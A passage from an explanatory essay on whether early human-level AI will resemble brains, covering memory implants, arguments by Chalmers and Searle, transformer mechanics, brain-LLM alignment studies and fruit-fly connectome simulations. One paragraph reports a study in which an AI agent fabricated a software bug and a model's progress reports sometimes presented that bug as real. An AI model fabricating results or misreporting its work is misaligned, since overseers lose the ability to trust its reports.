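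These human results are medically encouraging, but they are weak evidence that an implant can reproduce the function of the hippocampus, because the patients still had one and the implant may have strengthened signals that were already there. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, from the same research programme, acknowledges that a true prosthesis must replace the region's output. The rat experiment came closer to replacement, though only for one connection and one task. Mo and colleagues note that nobody has established how far the human result generalises, and another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory".

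Both the lobster circuit and the implant show that an artificial part can work in a living network without copying the biological mechanism. They are weaker evidence that engineers can ignore the brain, because in each case the researchers needed recordings from the kind of neurons they wanted to imitate, and for the implant they needed recordings from each patient. An uploader would need that sort of data for an entire brain. Someone building an AI from scratch needs none of it, because the AI does not have to fit into an existing brain.

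### Replacing every neuron

Moravec also imagined replacing the whole brain. In *After Life*, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates them. The patient gets a button that temporarily switches control from the tissue to the simulation. Once the patient has pressed it several times and noticed no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and a computer is running the patient's mind.

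Chalmers uses a similar story to argue that experience would survive. He assumes that each replacement responds to its inputs exactly as the original neuron did, so the patient's behaviour never changes and the patient goes on claiming to be conscious. Chalmers sees three possibilities for what the patient actually experiences.

Experience might vanish all at once, when the surgeon replaces a single neuron. But the surgeon could instead replace that neuron piece by piece. Experience would then either fade gradually or depend entirely on some still smaller piece, which is hard to believe.

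A patient's conscious experience might fade gradually as artificial parts replace more neurons. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white but sincerely describe bright colours and notice nothing wrong. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone who reasons normally could be so completely wrong about their own experience.

The remaining possibility is that experience stays the same throughout. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

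The fading case contains no contradiction, so the argument relies on its being implausible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning is damaged, while Chalmers's patient has nothing wrong by any test. Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises in horror that their experience is shrinking while their body keeps reporting that all is well. It is hard to see where that realisation could take place, because every part of the brain, including the parts involved in noticing a problem, is still doing what it would have done anyway.

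A more practical objection is that perfect replacements for neurons may be impossible. Chalmers admits that the operation can't begin if no computer can calculate everything a neuron does. His argument also applies only to machines that keep the brain's organisation neuron by neuron, so it gives no reason to think that a program organised entirely differently would be conscious, however capable it was.

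### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle's best-known argument supports the opposite conclusion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out other shapes that are perfect answers. Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?* explains that the room represents the computer, the rulebook the program, and the man the processor. Because the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

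One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the program might simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle first remarked that this was an odd proposal from a supporter of strong AI, because the theory's appeal had been that people could understand minds without knowing how brains work.

Searle then changed the story so that the man operates a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows the rulebook to open the right valves, and the answer eventually comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the system copies the pattern of the brain's signals but lacks the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

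Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, because wetness depends on the material. But some other properties depend only on organisation, so a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is about which kind of property consciousness is. Searle's pipe example relies on the feeling that plumbing couldn't understand anything, but someone who had never met a conscious animal might feel the same about brain tissue. Chalmers's replacement argument at least gives a reason for its conclusion, though it persuades only people who find the fading case absurd.

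Searle allowed that an artificial machine might have a mind if it had the brain's causal powers, but he denied that a program could supply them.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects specifically to mind uploading, which he says rests on three assumptions: that engineers can build realistic simulations of human brains, that these simulations would have conscious minds like the originals', and that the original people would survive in them. He considers the first two implausible and the third false. He does not believe in an immaterial soul and says he finds the idea of nonphysical things unintelligible.

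Research on crabs shows why the first assumption is hard to satisfy. The same identified neuron can have two to four times as many ion channels of a given kind in one crab as in another, even though both animals' stomachs keep a normal rhythm. An engineer who only wants the rhythm can therefore produce it in several ways, but someone copying a particular crab can't rely on average values. The differences between crabs may matter when the temperature changes or a new chemical reaches the circuit.

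Chalmers gives an example that supports doubts about the third assumption. If a scan leaves the original Dave alive, there is a biological Dave and a digital one, and most people would say the biological one is still Dave and keeps his possessions. Destroying the biological Dave would not obviously make the digital one Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

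These arguments do not rule out strong AI in the forecasting sense. Searle assumes from the start that his program's Chinese is perfect, and Piccinini's second and third assumptions concern consciousness and survival. For strong AI in Searle's own sense, the choice between emulating a brain and building a program from scratch matters only if he is wrong. If Chalmers is right, a sufficiently exact emulation qualifies, but it remains open whether a program built from scratch does.

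### Matching on new inputs and after learning

The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of functional reproduction, a computer that stores every possible conversation up to a certain length and answers each question by looking up what comes next. According to Scientific American, Block concluded that it would pass Turing's test but be only as intelligent as a toaster.

The machine is useful as a warning, but nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. A real machine has to generalise from the cases it was built or trained on, and it may do so differently from a brain that gives the same answers in every test.

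Two tiny networks show how this can happen. Each multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. Suppose the two inputs are equal in every test.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output for the tested input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output for the new input (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights after learning to output 0 for (1, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
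| Output for (1, 1) after learning | 0 | 0.5 |

The two networks agree on every test but disagree on the first new input. Training them both on the correct output with the same rule removes that disagreement, but they then give different answers to (1, 1), where they used to agree.

The memory implant has the same weakness. Its designers fitted the model to spikes recorded during particular tasks, and a good fit there doesn't guarantee good predictions in the rest of a person's life. The synapses between CA3 and CA1 also change as people learn, so a model with fixed settings would gradually become less accurate. The designers could refit it periodically while the original connection still worked, but once it had failed they would have no working connection to record from.

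Emulation has this problem too, because an emulator also replaces biological mechanisms with something else, but the parts it replaces are smaller. Someone who reproduces each neuron's behaviour, including how it changes with experience, is much more likely to match the whole brain in new situations than someone who reproduces only the person's conversation. However, reproducing smaller parts requires far more measurements.

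An engineer who wants general ability can avoid most of the difficulty of reproducing a particular person. The machine still has to cope with new inputs, which developers can check by testing it on problems it has not seen. But it doesn't have to give the answer that a particular person would have given, or learn what that person would have learned from a bad experience. If it learns well in some other way, the engineer has succeeded, while an uploader with the same result would have made a different person.

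## Large language models, built mostly without copying the brain

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most general artificial systems of 2026, so they are the main evidence about what engineers build first. Their builders took the general idea of a neural network from biology but chose nearly everything else because it worked on computers.

### How a language model works

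A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text. Training repeats four steps over trillions of tokens:

1. The program turns each token in a passage into a list of numbers.
2. The network uses these lists to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The program checks which token really came next and calculates the error, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.
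4. The program adjusts every weight slightly to make the error smaller.

Suppose the passage is "Anna dropped the cup because she" and the next word is "slipped". If the network gives "slipped" a probability of 10%, the error is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. At 50%, the error is about 0.7. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to write them out.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, which works out how much each weight affects the error. Take a network with just two weights in a row, 0.5 and 3. An input of 2 becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1 after the first weight and 3 × 1 = 3 after the second. If the correct output is 2, and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is 0.5. The program then works backwards from the output, which is 1 too high:

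- The second weight received a signal of 1, so its effect on the error is 1 × 1 = 1.
- The first weight received a signal of 2, and its output then passed through the second weight, so its effect is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

Subtracting a hundredth of each effect leaves weights of 0.44 and 2.99. The output falls to 2.63 and the error to 0.2.

Attention lets the network use earlier words to interpret later ones. In 2017, Google researchers built the transformer around attention. They designed it for translation, but it is now the usual design for language models. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the token's query matches the key of each earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values.

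If the query for "she" scores 2 against the key for "Anna" and 0 against the key for "cup", the weights for those two words are proportional to e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1. With no other words counted, the weights are 88% and 12%. The network therefore adds mostly information about Anna to its representation of "she". A large model does this many times in each of its dozens of layers, with ordinary neural-network units in between.

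To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. Before releasing a model, developers also train it on examples of good answers and reward it for things like correct solutions to maths problems. After that, its weights stay fixed.

### Comparison with the brain

Language models and brains are most alike in their use of prediction. The error in step 3 is also a standard measure of how surprising a word is, and *Linguistics and human brain* reports that this measure reliably predicts the brain's electrical responses to language. *Brain-AI convergence* describes the language areas of the cortex as a hierarchy of predictors. In such theories, each level predicts the activity of the level below, while a language model's training scores only its predictions of tokens.

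The learning rules differ much more. In the two-weight example, the program needed the value of the second weight, 3, to adjust the first, whereas a synapse seems to use only local information.

The brain also has no separate training phase, since its synapses keep changing while it works. But a chatbot given someone's name in one conversation won't have it in the next unless other software saves the name and adds it to the model's input.

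For each token, signals pass through a transformer's layers once, from first to last. In the brain, many areas of the cortex are connected in both directions, so activity can circulate. A standard transformer can only send a result back to its first layer by writing a token and reading it again. Its units also pass on numbers at every step, whereas neurons send spikes.

| Level | Language model | Resemblance to a brain |
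|---|---|---|
| Material | Silicon chips | None |
| Cells | Units that add up weighted inputs, without spikes or dendrites | Very slight |
| Wiring | A stack of similar layers, with attention linking each token to earlier ones | Very slight |
| Learning rules | Backpropagation, then fixed weights | Slight, since both learn from errors of prediction |
| Internal representations | Patterns that stand for words, topics and steps in reasoning | Partial, and researchers disagree about how much |
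| Behaviour | Fluent writing and answers to questions | Strong in writing, weak in physical tasks |

Language models' writing resembles people's, and some of their internal representations may resemble those in brains. Engineers did not plan the second resemblance. For example, some models track their position in a line of text with features that respond to particular positions, a little like the "place cells" in a mouse's brain that respond to particular locations.

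### What they can do in 2026

In 2026, Nautilus reported that ChatGPT had been used to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, which shows how well language models can do at their best. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) gives a better idea of their range. The study looked inside Anthropic's Claude models as they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a picture of a face, noticed a bug in some code, and identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. A person would normally need training in two professions to do the last two.

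The same study gives an example of a serious weakness, dishonesty about failed work. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, records of 27 long tasks in which an AI agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and created one by editing the code. When asked for a progress report, Haiku averaged 0.25 on a dishonesty scale where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Further training reduced the average to 0.07. Language models also lack lasting memory, had uneven results on Zenil's prediction test, and handle unfamiliar physical surroundings poorly.

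People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level ability. Those who think it does can note that no person knows as many languages or subjects as a leading model, and that few people could have contributed to that mathematical problem. Under one definition of AGI, human-level means only at least as intelligent as an average human, and it is getting hard to find a short written test that an average adult would pass and a leading model would fail.

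By a stricter standard, language models have not reached human level because they can't yet do everything an average adult can. An average adult can start a new job, learn from mistakes and remember the lessons a year later. *A Definition of AGI* includes storing long-term memories among the abilities that a human-level machine needs. An average adult can also tidy a stranger's kitchen.

The disagreement matters less for premise 3 than one might expect, because no emulation or closely brain-like system comes near language models' range of abilities. A defender of the premise can still argue that brains have exactly the abilities that language models lack, so engineers may need neuroscience for the last step. That could be right, especially about lifelong learning. But the resulting machine would combine one or two mechanisms from the brain with much that is unrelated to it.

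### Predicting brain scans from a language model

Most of the evidence that language models represent language as brains do comes from studies that use a model's activity to predict brain recordings. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) follows the usual procedure:

1. Seven people listen to autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels.
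2. The researchers run the words of the same stories through a language model and record its internal activity. They allow for a delay of 2 to 8 seconds, because blood flow responds slowly.
3. For each voxel, they use nine stories to fit a formula that predicts its signal as a weighted sum of the model's activity. A penalty on large weights keeps the formula from fitting noise.
4. They use the formula to predict the signal during a story they had held back, and calculate the correlation with the real signal.

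No prediction can be perfect, because a person's scans vary even when the story is the same. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score possible with the data, for instance by checking how well one person's scans predict another's. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.5 and the model reaches 0.3, it achieves 60% of the ceiling. Some researchers square both numbers to get the share of variance explained, which makes the same result 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 36%. The seven-person study analysed only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.4, so its scores describe the parts of the brain with the clearest signals.

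In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues published the study that made this approach famous. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. For the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner (nine in one experiment and six in another). For the second, five people read sentences while electrodes recorded from their brains. For the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. OpenAI's GPT2-XL scored highest, and on the short passages it reached 100% of the noise ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, too, may be built to predict the next word. Strangely, models with random weights also did quite well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design was brain-like.

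A score of 100% means that GPT2-XL's predictions were as good as the estimated noise allowed, not that the model fully explained how the brain reads. Each voxel in a typical scan also contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so even a perfect score would reveal very little about what any one of them was doing.

### Simpler explanations of the scores

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings, concentrating on the short passages. They found that earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before choosing which to hold back for testing, so many test sentences had close neighbours in the training data. This was a serious problem because brain signals drift slowly, which makes scans taken close together look alike.

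To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about language. With shuffled data, it beat GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

They then put each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data. Sentence length and position in the passage now accounted for the random-weight model's success. Most of the trained model's score came from those two features plus static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. The meanings of words in context and the structure of sentences added only a little.

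*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also found that information about position matters a lot. But it compared the language models with similar transformers trained on other kinds of data and concluded that the match depends on human language.

These recordings came from very few people. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models' activity predicted brain activity in all three languages, in largely the same regions. But representations that took context into account did not consistently beat static ones, and the choice of layer made little difference. If a transformer's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, different layers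 should have matched different regions.

Most of the models in that study were versions of BERT, a much older and smaller design than those behind current chatbots. Newer models may use context in ways that fit the brain better. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity both when people spoke and when they listened, and that they matched it particularly well when given more of the earlier conversation.

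*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Jia required a model to predict brain activity better than a series of controls, including random numbers and the model's own activity shifted in time. No model passed in any of the 414 comparisons. The method did detect an artificial signal that Jia had planted, so it could give a positive result. However, only 35 comparisons produced a positive correlation even before the controls, which suggests that the setup was bad at predicting brain activity. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on language models.

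Other researchers see a deeper resemblance. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts a model's internal features into functional groups, much as neuroscientists divide the cortex into areas. These groups predicted brain scans of people listening to stories better than standard measures of language. Some of the claimed correspondences are less convincing because another language model judged how close they were.

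*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) has better evidence because it changed the models instead of only measuring them. It trained a model to lose its match with brain recordings while still predicting text, and that model did worse on linguistic tests than a comparison model that kept the match. Training a model to match the recordings more closely improved its results. This modestly supports premise 3, since it suggests that brain data can improve a language model.

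A language model may do worse on linguistic tests after training removes its match with brain scans, even if it doesn't work like a brain. The match may come from information about word meanings and grammar, which the tests also require, so removing the match would damage that information. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) found that a small part of a model's representations is enough to carry the match, and that this part differs from the one in which the model's activity varies most. A model can therefore match the scans well even if much of what it represents has no counterpart in them.

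The idea that brains and language models match because both predict the next word has also lost support. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* argues that learning to predict text is just a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain scans. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that there is still no agreed test for telling a shared mechanism from a correlation. The studies do support the claim that models and brains represent some of the same information about language.

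### A workspace that nobody designed

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a different kind of resemblance, asking whether Claude had anything like the shared workspace described by global workspace theory. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace with limited room, which broadcasts it to the other systems. A person can then talk about it and reason with it.

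They started with what a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is

scores = W × J × h

Here h is the model's internal state at some layer, and J is the average effect, over 1,000 passages, that a small change in h has on the final layer, at that point in the text or later. W is the table the model uses to turn the final layer into token scores. Averaging picks out what the model could say in many situations, not only what it is about to say in one.

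For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, this kind of swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

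Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model used these patterns for some tasks and not others. They gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This is similar to the difference between what people can report and what they do automatically.

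Removing the most active of these patterns had little effect on the model's ability to judge grammar or sentiment, but reduced its accuracy on the multi-step questions to near zero. Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" goes a bit too far, since the damage to maths was much smaller when the model could write out its steps.

The patterns make up less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so the workspace is small, as the theory predicts. But it has no circulating activity to keep a thought going, and the researchers found no clearly separate specialised systems for it to connect. The model also relies less on its workspace for memory than a person does, because attention can retrieve earlier internal states exactly, while a person's short-term memory fades within seconds.

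The study takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. It shows that some information is available for reporting and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. The experiments do not test the separate question of whether anything with access consciousness also has feelings. Removing the patterns made Claude's language flatter and more mechanical when it described its own experiences, but also when it described other people's. The patterns therefore affect how the model writes about feelings in general.

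Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop the theory and believe that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, so they consider the result more significant than others do. Even they warn against close comparisons with people, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

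In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues accept that Claude has a special set of representations it can report and reason with. They are not yet convinced that these form a single workspace, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on the model's output and so would tend to pick out influential ones even if they had little else in common. The four remain very uncertain about subjective experience.

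Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on another model, which makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Claude.

If the workspace is real, the first artificial minds might resemble brains in an important respect, as the argument for brain-like minds predicts. But nobody copied the workspace from a brain. It emerged because it helped the network predict text, and the researchers used neuroscience only afterwards, to recognise what they had found. The resemblance therefore does not support premise 3 or premise 4.

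### Copying minds through text

A defender of premise 3 might reply that engineers did copy the human mind, but from people's writing rather than their brains. People wrote most of the training text, and a good way to predict what a person will write next is to represent some of what that person knows and wants. This explains why language models seem much more human than chess programs do.

Even so, text contains more information about its subject than about the machinery that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model that learned only from written records of chess games. Inside it, researchers found a representation of the board and an estimate of a player's skill. These facts about the game and the player help to predict the next move. The records contain no information about how the player's neurons chose the moves, since any method that chose the same moves would have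 left the same records.

A language model can explain its arithmetic as a person would but compute the answer differently. The two neuroscientists cite earlier work by the same Anthropic group on how Claude adds. Given 36 + 59, the model estimated the size of the answer in one set of features, worked out the last digit in another, and combined the two. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had learned from human text, rather than the method it had developed in training.

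The model's working looks more human on longer sums because the problem itself fixes the order of the steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, which is the order anyone has to follow to work the sum out as written.

Language models do not fully imitate people even in behaviour. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* notes that they do not reliably predict how long people take to read different parts of a text. Written text does not record reading times, so the models had little opportunity to learn them.

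Language models also do not copy any particular person. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had only learned to predict text, but that workspace did not favour any one point of view. The perspective of a helpful assistant appeared after later training. In people, a workspace and a sense of self are much harder to separate. A model with no fixed point of view can continue a letter from almost anybody, which is useful in a general-purpose machine. But like the model trained on a diary, it has to invent whatever the writer left out.

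## Simulating a fruit fly's brain from its wiring

Language models are based very little on actual brains. Some neuroscientists instead map a single animal's brain and use the map to simulate it on a computer. Much of this work uses the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain is about the size of a poppy seed. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring map, of a female fly's brain. In 2026 another group published the connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord.

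### How to make a connectome

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, describe how they mapped the male fly.

1. Staining. They dissected out the nervous systems of many flies and stained them with heavy metals, which show up under an electron microscope. They checked 44 of them closely with X-rays and kept the best one.
2. Slicing. A heated knife cut it into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick.
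3. Imaging. A microscope scanned the surface of a slab, an ion beam shaved off 8 nanometres, and the microscope scanned again, about 2,500 times per slab. Seven machines did this for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.
4. Automatic tracing. Software joined the slabs and followed each neuron from image to image. Other programs found the synapses and guessed from their appearance which neurotransmitter each one releases.
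5. Proofreading. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. A team of 29 people spent three years correcting this, which came to about 44 person-years of work.

AI does a lot of this work. It also draws the missing tissue where slabs meet, as a Google researcher explains in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

The finished map has 166,691 neurons, and Berg and colleagues are confident that these are essentially all the neurons anyone could trace. The connections are less complete. The software detected 312 million of them, but only 40.1% join two proofread neurons:

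312 million × 0.401 ≈ 125 million

This probably explains why IBTimes Australia gives more than 300 million connections and Gizmodo (2026) gives 125 million. Most of the other connections lead to loose fragments, 84.6 million of which remain, nearly all tiny. If the losses were spread evenly, the connections' relative strengths would stay the same, but the tracing is better in some regions than in others.

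### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female connectome into a working model of 127,400 neurons. (Wang and colleagues later ran a version of it on Loihi 2 chips.) Each neuron is of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up its inputs, leaks back towards a resting voltage, and spikes if it reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it between spikes:

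dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the push from recent inputs. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the push fades. When another neuron spikes, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is plus if the other neuron excites its targets and minus if it inhibits them.

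If a resting neuron receives a spike through 200 excitatory synapses, the push, g, starts at 200 × 0.275 = 55 millivolts. In each one-millisecond step, the voltage rises by a twentieth of the difference between g and the amount the voltage has already risen, and g falls by a fifth.

| Milliseconds after the input arrives | Push g (millivolts) | Voltage v (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.0 |
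| 1 | 44.0 | −49.3 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.7 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.6 |

The threshold is −45, so the neuron spikes at the fourth step. Its voltage returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds, and g goes back to zero. If an inhibitory neuron with 60 synapses had fired at the same moment, the push would have started at only 140 × 0.275 = 38.5 millivolts. The voltage would have peaked at about −46, so the neuron would not have spiked.

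Every neuron in the model has the same threshold, resting voltage and time constants, which Shiu and colleagues took from earlier work on flies. They fitted only the constant 0.275, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. A language model has billions of fitted numbers, so it is surprising that a brain model with one can do anything recognisable.

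### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of the tube, so Shiu and colleagues treated firing in MN9 as the start of feeding. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

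They then compared the model with living flies. They used flies with genes that make chosen neurons respond to light, switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This may be the source of Futurism's report that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

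Overall, Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments were correct. These include the 106 above. Of the other 58, 84% were correct. The predictions are fairly coarse, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to drink. The researchers do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Neither 91% nor 95% measures how much of a fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces.

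Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons reduced feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar, and living flies behaved the same way.

The grooming experiments used a separate circuit, which makes flies clean their antennae when something touches them. The model correctly identified the main types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to this behaviour. Two groups of antennal neurons connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that the first group would activate aBN1 strongly and the second would not, which nobody could have worked out by counting synapses. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel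 its effect, but the researchers had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

The model's failures mostly involve things that are missing from the wiring diagram. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a real fly, a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by switching off another inhibitory neuron that is normally active, and the model misses this. The model is also wrong about a type called Usnea, which further experiments suggested relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

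The model's results depend heavily on Shiu and colleagues' assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, always inhibits them. When they tried the opposite assumption, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain", according to Futurism.

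Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Food activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
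3. The program reads a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It turns their activity into simple instructions to turn, walk faster, groom or feed.
4. Separate controllers carry out the instructions, and the fly's new position changes what it senses.

The wiring influenced when the simulated fly turned, groomed and ate, but its leg movements came from controllers that other software had trained to imitate real flies. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The simulated fly also had a model of the visual system, but its signals hardly affected behaviour, and Eon calls them "decorative".

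The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the connection to the body.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly if engineers attached it to the body in this way. Without more details, he could not tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

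### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues had already begun an experiment that bears on Turaga's point. In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), they attached the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, pairing sensors with neurons at random. They left the worm's network unchanged and trained a second network to convert its motor neurons' activity into movements of the fly's legs.

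The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The worm's network only had to produce activity that varied with the position of the body, and the trained network turned that activity into walking.

For example, suppose a network has two output neurons, and the controller should give 1 (lift the leg) when the foot is on the ground and 0 when it is in the air.

| | Activity, foot on ground | Activity, foot in air | Weights after training | Controller's outputs |
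|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 1 and 0 |
| A differently wired network | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 3 and −1 | 1 and 0 |

In the first row, for instance, 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. Training finds weights that work for either network, as long as the two situations produce different enough activity. The leg moves correctly with either network, so we can't tell by watching it whether the wiring is right.

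Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, though they do not report trying one. Their reasoning is convincing, because all the learning took place in the added network.

I don't think this makes Eon's fly meaningless. Eon read the fly's commands from neurons with known roles in turning, grooming and feeding, and the feeding circuit had passed the shuffling test in 2024. But nobody outside the company could tell how much of the fly's path to the food depended on the wiring. Eon could find out by shuffling the connections and checking whether the fly still reaches the food.

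### The male fly plays Doom

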